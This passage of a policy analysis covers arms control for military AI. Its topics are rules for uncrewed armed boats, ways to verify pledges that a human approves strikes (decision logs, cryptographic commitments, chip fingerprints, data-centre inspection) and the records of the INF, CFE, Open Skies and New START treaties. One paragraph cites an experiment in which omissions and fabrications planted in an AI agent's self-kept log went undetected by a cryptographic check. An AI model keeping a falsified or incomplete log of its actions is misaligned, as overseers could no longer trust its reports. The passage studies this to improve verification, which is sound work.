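Horowitz and Scharre's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents would make some alerts unnecessary by regulating visible behaviour, as the 1972 agreement does. A rule for the shoal might require an uncrewed boat to stay 500 metres from foreign vessels and point its gun away from them. If the first boat had kept that distance, it would not have made the fast approach that the second boat's software classified as an attack.

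The drafters would have to be more exact than their predecessors in 1972. A captain can judge what "well clear" means in fog or a narrow channel, but an engineer has to define it precisely enough for software to apply. If each navy chose its own distance, an approach that one considered normal might set off the other's weapons. A common distance would prevent that, but if it were 500 metres, a hostile navy could send its boats to 501 metres all day without breaking the rule.

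The yearly review might work better for autonomous boats than for crewed ships in one respect. An admiral who accepted a complaint in 1975 had to change the habits of many captains, while a navy could now correct the software on all its autonomous boats at once. The other side could see at the next encounter whether those boats kept further away. But a faulty update would spread just as quickly, so the two sides would need to meet more than once a year.

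An autonomous incidents agreement would also have to cover how crewed ships treat uncrewed craft. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its having a crew under an officer's command, so it is debatable whether an uncrewed boat qualifies. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the vessel that had launched it was nearby. China returned the drone five days later and said it had wanted to protect passing ships. A navy would be much more reluctant to seize a boat with sailors aboard. If states regard uncrewed craft as safe to ram or capture, incidents could become more common even if the software never makes a mistake.

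China would still have reason to resist rules that protect American drones near its coast, since they would help the United States continue its surveillance. But China's own fleet of uncrewed craft may give it more reason to want such rules, particularly if those craft begin to operate near American forces in the wider Pacific.

There is much less to observe in a cyberattack. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, Sisson and Jiang each present a proposal from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue that would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems without a human decision.

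Their rules could make clear what a call on the incident channel is about. If American engineers found a Chinese AI agent inside a nuclear command network, Washington could ask whether a person had sent it there. Beijing would be admitting an attack if it said yes and a loss of control if it said no, so it would be tempted to deny that the agent was Chinese. The engineers might be unable to prove otherwise.

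A rule against any intrusion into those networks would be easier to judge, because the victim would not have to find out whether a person or a machine had made the decision. It would still have to work out which country was responsible. Both governments would also have to stop spying on the systems they most want to understand, and neither has offered to.

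## What can be verified about a military AI system

A navy can measure how close a rival's boat comes, but it cannot see whether a person or a program made the decision to fire. Finding out would require verification, an independent way to check whether a state does what it says. Cold War treaties relied on satellites for much of their verification, using them to count launchers, which worked because missile silos are fixed in place.

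The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two were hard to tell apart from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors used a detector to identify each missile by the neutrons its warheads gave off. They argue that AI has nothing comparable. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods are not yet good enough to settle disagreements among experts, so they are unlikely to settle disagreements between rival governments.

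Suppose inspectors visit a naval port and correctly count 40 armed patrol boats. Even if they could also tell which boats need an operator's permission to fire, the navy could change that with an update after they left. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) calls this the software update problem. Finding the software before it reaches the boats is no easier, because a company that surveys fish stocks could use the same cameras, chips and much of the same code. Once a navy has one copy of a program that fires without permission, it can make thousands more for almost nothing.

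### Why states refuse the inspections they need

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often save money by agreeing to keep their relative strength the same. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals fail to agree because inspectors would learn too much. Someone who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each rival expects the other to cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

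In a model of arms control, one state might arm in secret while the other monitors it. The first state keeps to a deal only if it is likely enough to be caught cheating, which sets a minimum for how much the second must be able to see. But the more the second state sees, the better it would do in a war. Past some point it would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible.

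In an invented example, keeping the deal is worth 20 more to the first state than being caught, and a finished weapon is worth 60 more than being caught. A secret weapons programme lowers the state's payoff by 1 a year and has a 10 percent chance of success each year, so cheating gains the state 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5. The state loses the 20 if the programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if it fails and the rival detects it. If the rival's detection rate is *d*, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*), which outweighs the gain once *d* is above about 17 percent. If the first state can safely tolerate inspections that would catch it half the time, a deal can allow much more inspection than is needed to deter cheating.

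If the programme succeeds 30 percent of the time and everything else stays the same, the gain from cheating rises to 17, and the rival has to detect at least 79 percent of attempts. That is far more detection than the first state can tolerate, so the deal fails, even though both states would have been better off with it.

Military software resembles the second case. A navy that has already written a program to fire without permission could install it on every boat overnight. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be more intrusive when the banned item is small, quick to deploy, spread over many sites or similar to something the deal allows. They expect inspections to be more dangerous when other secrets are kept nearby. All of these conditions apply to a boat's firing software. The same computer is likely to hold the code that recognises targets and the tactics for approaching them.

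Coe and Vaynman's best-known case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, such as opposition from hawks who reject any treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks would have less to object to if governments could accept inspections strict enough to deter cheating. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but come from only three historical settings, which Coe and Vaynman chose.

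In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine which technologies are hardest to inspect without exposing secrets. They consider whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

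| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, armoured vehicles: deals possible if inspections are restricted or states rely on their own intelligence |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology: deals possible with intrusive inspections | Recent drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no deals |

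A technology can move in or out of the "dead zone", where arms control tends to fail. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow refused American inspections of both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so Washington stopped asking for inspections. Satellites moved into the dead zone as they took on more jobs, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

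Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the dead zone. The placement makes sense because armies use AI for logistics, intelligence and targeting, companies use it for nearly everything, and the evidence of what a system is for lies inside its code. But it is a prediction, since AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and only five of the 24 were ever in the dead zone. Deals also depend on more than technology. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

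The table leaves out another difficulty with promises about human control. A rival can see that a patrol boat with a gun is a military vessel, but it also has to tell whether the boat is in a human-controlled or an autonomous mode, and both modes are military.

### Checking a pledge on weapons in the field

The pledge "a human approves every major strike" would be hard to check even if two governments agreed on what "approves" and "major" mean, which the United States and China have not done in public. Because the pledge covers every major strike, a single unapproved one would break it, and evidence that a hundred others were approved would not rule that out.

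| Method | What it would show about the pledge | What it would expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching outward behaviour | That a strike happened, and sometimes that no operator was in contact | Nothing the rival cannot already see | Available now |
| Witnessed tests | That the boat tested needs a signal before it can fire | Details of the weapon's design | Technically possible; states may refuse |
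| Logs of human decisions | That someone recorded an approval before the strike | Procedures and intelligence, once the log is opened | Mostly existing technology |
| Inspecting data centres | Almost nothing | The size and layout of the site | Available now |
| Records of computing use | Which computers were busy, and when | Patterns of work | From available now to years away |
| Cryptographic proofs about code | Which program ran, but not who approved the strike | Little, if they work | Slow for large models; missing hardware for weapons |

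Observing a system from outside is the easiest method. If an uncrewed boat attacks a ship, the victim knows when the ship was hit and roughly what hit it. If the victim was jamming every radio link to the boat at the time, no operator can have approved the shot at that moment, though an officer might have authorised it before the boat left port. A boat that always stops fighting when it loses contact is probably waiting for a signal. But Harack and colleagues point out that an automated system elsewhere could send that signal, so radio contact does not show that a person gave permission.

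Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless recommend rules about behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, because nobody has to open a weapon or read its code to check compliance. They admit that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable when a boat comes too close, but it is much less so for a major strike, because the first violation could start the war that the pledge was meant to prevent.

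In a witnessed test, the host could open a boat and show inspectors that the software cannot reach the firing circuit until an operator's signal closes a switch. Inspectors would learn much more from this than from a demonstration at sea, where they cannot know who is in control. Harack and colleagues think such a test is technically possible but doubt that states would allow it, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat the weapon. Inspectors would also need some way to repeat the check for every boat of the type. The navy could rewire the boats later, although another inspection, an informer or a captured wreck might reveal the change.

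The host could instead show that the boat's computer is too weak to fight on its own, but this might stop being true as software becomes more efficient. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and recognising a ship and firing at it is a fairly narrow use.

### Logs of who approved what

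Of these methods, only a log deals directly with human approval. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for civilian AI systems, sets out what a record of a human decision should contain: who the approver was, what authority they had, what information they saw, what they decided and when, and any changes they made. It also requires a rule for when nobody is available, such as asking another approver or stopping. A navy would need such a rule for a boat whose radio is jammed, and only stopping would clearly keep the pledge.

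No navy would hand such records to a rival during a crisis, but cryptography could let it delay disclosure. The navy's computer turns each record into a short string of characters, called a commitment, and sends only the string. The rival cannot read the record from the string, but if the navy later discloses the record, anyone can check that the two match. Harack and colleagues trace a version of this idea to a 2013 proposal by Gubrud and Altmann and say it would need no speculative technology. Sending the strings in daily or weekly bundles would hide how many weapons were operating. Craft that stay out for months could have trouble storing their records.

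The scheme shows that nobody changed a record after sending the string, but not that the log was true or complete to begin with. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 28 omissions and fabrications were planted in a log kept by an AI agent's own software. A cryptographic check on that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

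The victim of a strike knows when it was hit, which gives it something like an outside log. Suppose the navy has to deposit a commitment for each approval before it fires. After a strike, the victim can ask to see the matching record, and if there is none, the navy has broken the pledge. This makes even a secret log somewhat useful, because the navy can no longer invent an approval afterwards. But it works only if the victim can trace the strike to that navy and someone can make the navy open the record, which might take years if the record contains intelligence about the target.

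A genuine approval can also involve very little judgment. If software proposes 300 targets an hour, an officer who has to approve each one has 12 seconds per target. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* warns that approving every action separately may encourage people to trust the machine too readily, and notes that approval for a defined batch can still be checked. The pledge covers "every major strike", so the two governments would have to decide whether one approval for a batch of 50 satisfies it. A log could show how long the officer took and what was on the screen, but not whether the officer thought about the decision.

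People who work with the system may be a better source of evidence than its log. Operators who used to approve strikes would notice if the system began striking without their approval. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though they were writing about large AI projects. They say that results would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. In a military unit, those people may be few and very loyal. A government would also be unlikely to let its officers report to a rival, so in practice much of this information would have to come from spies.

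### Proving which program is on board

Even with a perfect log, the rival could not tell whether the boat was able to fire without approval. The navy would have to show that a particular program always waits for approval and that the boat runs that program. If a neural network controls the decision, showing that the program always waits runs into the difficulty Fujimoto and Benz describe, although a simple switch outside the network would be easier to check.

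For the second part, Harack and colleagues describe a device that would encrypt the program with a key unique to the boat and produce a "fingerprint" of it, a short code that changes if the program does. Inspectors could compare fingerprints later, perhaps even on wreckage, without being able to read the program. Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware and inspection facilities. Harack and colleagues guess that several years of focused work might be enough to build them, but describe feasibility as very uncertain.

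A stricter version would tie one program permanently to one boat. This would solve the update problem by forbidding updates, but the navy then could not correct dangerous faults, such as the boat's bad training in the shoal case.

Chips could also enforce simple rules. Consumer satellite navigation receivers already have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide a missile. A chip might likewise block a weapon's release without a signed approval. But armed forces dislike equipment that can switch itself off in combat, and a chip that checks complicated rules would need extra computing power on the boat. Harack and colleagues consider such enforcement highly speculative for weapons.

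### Checking large models in data centres

Inspectors can check the training of a large AI model more easily than they can check a patrol boat, because training takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. The chips are expensive, use a lot of power and stay in one place, so counting them is useful here. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that declared computers did what their owner says and that there are no large undeclared ones.

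Inspecting data centres would help with verification. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and classes on-site inspection as deployable now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. Remote video inspection could fill some of these gaps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes it as relatively established, medium in cost and intrusive only while the equipment is being set up. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that do not work yet.

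A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

Neither method finds a site that a government has hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats undeclared computing as a critical challenge and examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data center hidden under the sea. Large-scale training is probably hard to hide anywhere because it needs so much power, but a government could still adapt a finished model for military use at a much smaller site.

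Records of computing use would show more about what a known site is doing. Cloud companies already record chip hours, power and network traffic for billing. Ansari reports that software has used such data to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the owner cooperated, but that nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to disguise the work. Power readings alone cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation.

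*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a group of computers and the outside world. Inspectors could then compare the recording with the owner's account without having to trust the chips inside. Meters built into the chips could be more exact but are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for the new chips to spread. If work began at the end of 2026, the meters would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

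Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a computer ran a certain model on certain data without revealing either, but they are still very slow. Harack and colleagues write that most ways of checking a model's runs take many times longer than the runs themselves. To them, only a less robust kind of proof, in which the chip signs a statement of what it ran, seems fast enough to use at scale.

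Inspectors could also save time by checking only a random sample of runs. The owner would commit to a record of every run, and inspectors would repeat the sample in a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. If 1 percent of runs broke the rules, repeating 300 would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Sampling suits rules about training or mass use, where a violation involves a great deal of computing. But an unapproved strike might need only one run, and if that run were among a million, repeating 300 would almost certainly miss it.

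These methods have reached small pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two of them. One is the firm's own system for repeating computations on one rack of Nvidia chips. The other is a testbed run by Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures too. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo builds such tools and stands to gain from that support.

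Most of this would not show whether a human approves strikes, except where software helps plan them. A major strike is more likely to be planned on servers at a headquarters than on a patrol boat. If those servers recorded every recommendation, checks at a neutral data centre might later confirm, for example, that the model proposed a target and an officer accepted it 20 minutes afterwards. Harack and colleagues hope that armed forces could eventually prove that they follow such rules without revealing where their computers are. A military would still have to connect foreign-approved equipment to some of its most secret systems.

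### How far the gap could close

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They think a crash programme could cover a few key sites in about a year, and that broader and more robust systems would take one to three years of intense work. For rules on AI weapons, they expect five years to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited". Weapons rules are slightly easier to verify today because inspectors can already learn a little from the hardware, but data centre rules would soon become easier to verify.

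Ansari is more worried about time, even for data centres. The mechanisms that treaties need most are the least developed, and governments can require them in new chips only while a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. That concentration may not last much longer than the development work. Ansari also thinks critics expect too much when they ask for tamper-proof chips. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show when someone has interfered, and AI chips could be held to the same standard.

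Vaynman and Volpe expect information problems to "doom the prospects for cooperation" on AI even after people understand the technology better. They assume that an inspector who looks closely enough to catch cheating will also learn other secrets. Harack and colleagues hope a computer can do the inspection and report only whether the owner followed the rules. If they are right, the conflict between detection and secrecy mostly disappears, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a deal is then always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

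Verification looks much more feasible for data centres than for weapons. Both sides can guard a data centre and watch it continuously, but a weapon such as an armed boat goes to sea, where its owner can alter it unobserved and its enemy can capture it. Harack and colleagues, the most optimistic of these writers about data centres, still expect detailed rules for weapons to remain politically very difficult.

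One recommended step that a government could take alone is to keep AI data centres away from advanced weapons and the factories that make or maintain them. Foreign inspectors could then visit the computers without seeing much else. Planning for this before construction would cost little, but moving a site later would cost a good deal more.

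## Whether binding agreements between rivals have held better

Making a hard-to-check promise about armed boats legally binding would not force a major power to keep it, because no court or police force can compel one to comply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States, which had already stopped taking part in the case, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Major powers remain wary of international courts. When Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the three pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in such courts, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

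A treaty between rivals therefore depends, like an informal promise, on detection and a penalty for cheating. The two navies at the shoal can show how much legal force might add. Suppose each gets 4 points a year by racing while the other holds back, 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Each values next year's points at 90 percent of this year's, and if one catches the other cheating, both race from then on. A navy then does better by cheating only if it expects to get away with it for at least seven years.

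If the promise were a treaty, and a navy exposed for breaking it lost one extra point, that penalty would deter the navy that expects exposure after seven years. But deterring a navy that expects to go undetected for ten years would take a penalty of nearly nine points, because the penalty would come later and the gains from cheating would have longer to add up. In this example, legal force helps, but it is a poor substitute for quick detection.

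### Six agreements compared

The table sets four treaties beside two understandings that had no legal force.

| Agreement | Legal form | Verification | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Treaty | Inspections until 2001, then satellites and other intelligence | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | Treaty | Yearly data and inspections | From 1992 | Russia stopped carrying it out in 2007 and left in 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
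| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | Surveillance flights over members' territory | From 2002 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; other members remain |
| New START | Treaty | Inspections, data and notifications | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Parallel announcements | None | From 1991 | No formal end; the United States says Russia kept only part of its word |
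| US–Chinese understanding on commercial cyber theft | Leaders' statement | None, beyond what victims could detect | From 2015 | No formal end; American officials were accusing China of breaking it by 2018 |

The INF and CFE treaties removed large numbers of weapons before they failed. Under the INF Treaty, Washington and Moscow had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, while inspectors from the other side watched. Members of the CFE Treaty destroyed or converted more than 50,000 tanks, guns and other heavy weapons. No one has shown that a voluntary measure for military AI has led a state to give up any weapon.

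The INF Treaty broke down over whether a Russian cruise missile violated it. The United States said Russia began testing the missile around 2008, seven years after the right to inspect had lapsed. It made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied that the missile could fly further than the treaty allowed, and said that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The treaty set an exact limit of 500 kilometres, but neither side accepted the other's evidence and nobody had the authority to rule on it.

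Russia stopped carrying out the CFE Treaty in 2007 by declaring a "suspension", which the treaty did not provide for. NATO members kept sending Russia their data for almost four years in the hope that it would return to the treaty, but it did not. Even governments that believe in reciprocity can evidently be slow to act on it, partly because the members of an alliance have to agree that the other side is not coming back.

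Before withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty, the Trump administration accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. The United States also had less to lose than its allies, since it could already see by satellite most of what the flights could show. A law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before announcing a withdrawal, but the administration treated the law as unconstitutional and did not do so.

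### How New START ended

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by February 2023. Each missile and heavy bomber had its own identifying number. A joint commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year to discuss complaints.

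Inspections under the New START treaty stopped by mutual agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that sanctions and visa rules kept its inspectors from flying to the United States. The United States replied that the exemption clause covered only specific problems at individual sites, and that Russian inspectors could travel. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission four days before it was due to start.

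Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. His foreign ministry cited a material breach by the United States and a fundamental change of circumstances, both of which international law recognises as possible grounds for suspending or leaving a treaty. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid. The two governments were arguing in legal terms, as Abbott and colleagues would expect of parties to a binding agreement, but they had no judge to settle the dispute.

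International law did shape the US response. Countermeasures must be proportionate and reversible, so the United States withheld its twice-yearly data in March and stopped its daily notifications in June. Between those two steps, it voluntarily published its totals. The countermeasures were meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but they did not.

Russia nevertheless promised to stay within the numerical limits, and it probably did for some time. Its last declaration, in September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the ceiling. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the State Department's view that Russia was likely under the limit at the end of that year, and that any excess in earlier months had not been militarily significant. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) attributes this uncertainty to the limits of satellites, which can count missiles, launchers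 and bombers fairly well but cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Without inspections, confidence about warhead numbers falls over time. NIPP (2023), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, dismissed the official reassurance as "little more than wishful" thinking. That criticism is too strong for launchers, which the United States could observe directly, but it is hard to rebut for warheads.

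In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's deployment limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He called abandoning them "a grave and short-sighted mistake", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government had not formally replied by the day before the treaty expired. On 5 February 2026, the day it expired, he rejected the offer and called for a better treaty, according to Arab News' *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026).

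Gottemoeller (2026), in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, acknowledges the common complaint that the treaty left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States. Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of the treaty, still favoured accepting the offer of a one-year extension. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports her warning to the Senate that if the United States started adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster.

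Since then, each country has had only the other's restraint to rely on. Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Liang also describes reported talks in Abu Dhabi about an informal six-month understanding, which a Kremlin spokesman confirmed but American officials did not. The American under-secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, pointed out that the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve. According to the Russian state news site Vesti.ru, the Russian envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained in July that Washington was ready to use this reserve, but conceded that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads.

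Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin said they were overdue (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). China refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller. In the Shenzhen declaration in November, the leaders promised a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with what they had decided. Meanwhile, stockpiles are growing. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads available for use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

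### Two promises without legal force

The largest informal disarmament step began on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, when President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. By a common estimate, the two sides took about 17,000 short-range warheads out of service under these pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. By contrast, START I, the treaty on long-range weapons that they had signed in the summer of 1991, took nine years to negotiate.

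Speed mattered because the Soviet Union was falling apart, and its warheads were scattered across republics that might soon be separate countries. The weapons had also lost much of their use. American nuclear artillery had been placed in West Germany to stop a Warsaw Pact invasion, but the Pact had dissolved in July. Both governments would have wanted these warheads under guard at home even if the other had done nothing.

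The United States completed its informal cuts, but Russia never gave figures that others could check, and American reports accuse it of keeping nuclear weapons for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate. Outside estimates now give Russia between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads and the United States about 200. DiNanno called this an "intolerable disadvantage" when he explained why New START was not worth extending. The informal cuts were enormous, but doubts about them made the next agreement harder to reach. Congress has also ordered the US navy to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would reverse part of Bush's cuts.

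The cyber understanding of September 2015 was a much less convincing success. Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. Ordinary spying remained acceptable. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 percent, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had just indicted five Chinese officers for hacking, and Xi was tightening his control of the armed forces. Hackers may also have become harder to detect.

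In the weeks before the summit, Washington had signaled that it was preparing sanctions, which gave China a specific reason to make the promise and to be careful for a while afterward. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was well outside the agreement, and American prosecutors charged two more hackers that December. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the threat of worse relations had lost much of its force. The agreement's wording also made breaches hard to establish, because they depended on why a file had been stolen. The victim of a stolen engine design would seldom learn whether it had gone to a state aircraft manufacturer or to the air force.

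### What legal form added

The treaties gave inspectors the right to enter sites that governments would otherwise have kept closed, including nuclear missile bases. Neither informal case included such a right. States can grant one without a treaty, as they did in the Vienna Document, but that document covers only conventional forces. Russia withdrew access under both kinds of agreement once relations were bad enough.

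Treaties also require states to give notice before withdrawing, six months for the INF Treaty and three for New START, so a rival has time to prepare or bargain. A state can avoid giving notice by "suspending" the treaty instead, as Russia did twice. Even so, governments outside the dispute could see that Russia had stopped doing something it was bound to do, whereas its failure to finish the reductions it promised in 1991 attracted little attention for years.

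Domestic law is probably the most underrated difference between binding and voluntary agreements. The US Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, and the treaty then stayed in force under Trump and Biden without either having to endorse it again. Biden was able to extend it within two weeks of taking office. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons had no such protection. But Trump's withdrawal from Open Skies shows that domestic law may do little to stop a president who is determined to leave.

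This record does not prove that legal form made the treaties last. Governments tend to write treaties about weapons they can count and limits they already expect to keep, so treaties should have a better record even if the law adds nothing. The political scientist Jana von Stein has argued that much of what looks like the effect of a treaty is this kind of selection. The six cases are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that promises last longest where keeping them suits both sides and each can see what the other does, and that legal force makes a promise harder to drop casually. If a treaty included the Political Declaration's testing clause, states would still be unable to tell who had broken it.

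### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the largest count of supporters, though Jurist notes that the 98 include states that are only open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations at once.

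The supporters conceded a lot to keep Russia and the United States on board. According to Løvold, the wording changed on the last night of talks from a "protocol" to an instrument with "binding and non-binding" elements, and then to just "an instrument". The Swiss government still called the result a significant step forward. Russia opposes binding rules, arguing that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

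If supporters go ahead with a treaty without the major powers, members that border a non-member may not feel able to stay, which is a more serious problem than Russia's legal argument. Russia never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all decided to leave it because of Russia. Defenders of such treaties reply that the mine ban changed behaviour well beyond its membership, and that open trade in mines nearly stopped. That is a fair answer for mines, which leave physical evidence wherever an army lays them, but it is less reassuring for a boat that becomes an autonomous weapon when someone changes a setting. Compliance might be easier to judge for a ban on machines that select human beings as targets than for a ban on autonomy in general, since at least the victims would be known, but investigators would still have to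 find out who or what had chosen them.

### A binding rule on nuclear decisions

The Global Commission on REAIM, the summits' expert group, wants a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But nuclear-armed states resist outside conditions on their arsenals, as RSIS observes. They would be very unlikely to let inspectors into a command bunker.

Even without inspectors, a state would gain little by cheating on a treaty to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. A government that automates retaliation wants its rival to know, because a secret system deters nobody. The Soviet Union did keep Perimeter largely secret, so this reasoning is not conclusive, but a state that secretly handed its launch decision to software would mostly endanger itself. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control, and China affirmed the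 need for human control in 2024. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable pledge. A treaty would add a duty to give notice before changing course, which might be the most valuable warning a rival could get. The nuclear powers could also write the treaty themselves and leave out the references to disarmament that put them off the UN resolution. The risk dialogue promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to start, if it takes place.

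### Rules that each side gains by keeping

Horowitz and Scharre's incidents agreement and the behavioural rules that Vaynman and Volpe favour both aim for promises that need little enforcement. If uncrewed boats at the shoal had to pass each other on the right, for example, a navy that programmed its boats to pass on the left would wreck them. India and Pakistan's binding treaty not to attack each other's nuclear installations also needs little enforcement. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, through several crises and without inspectors, because neither wants a reactor bombed. The treaty has held better than any of the four agreements in the table.

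The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained in 1996 why such successes can mislead. States comply well with agreements that ask them to do little more than they would have done anyway, so a good record may only mean that the agreement was shallow. The criticism applies to the rule of passing on the right, which does nothing to slow an arms race, and to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which was shallow in the same sense. No navy would give up an effective weapon for the sake of traffic rules. But a shallow rule could have prevented the fight at the shoal, which began when two boats misread each other.

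### Unilateral steps that invite a match

Bush's 1991 announcement is the model for this route because he acted first and then asked the Soviet Union to reciprocate. Putin's offer on New START shows how the approach can fail. He made his restraint depend on an American response after he had already shut out the inspectors, and the United States refused.

The United States tried something closer to Bush's method in April 2022, when it promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. More than 35 countries made the same promise, but Russia and China did not. Rivals may take advantage of such steps without matching them as friends do, so the best steps are those worth taking alone. The United States gave up little by making its promise, because debris threatens its satellites more than any other country's. A navy that would rather lose a boat than start a war could announce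 that its armed boats will stop and hold fire when they lose contact with their operators, and keep to this whatever its rival does. If the promise had a fixed term, such as two years, the navy could let it expire without embarrassment if the rival started to capture drifting boats.

### Agreements among middle powers

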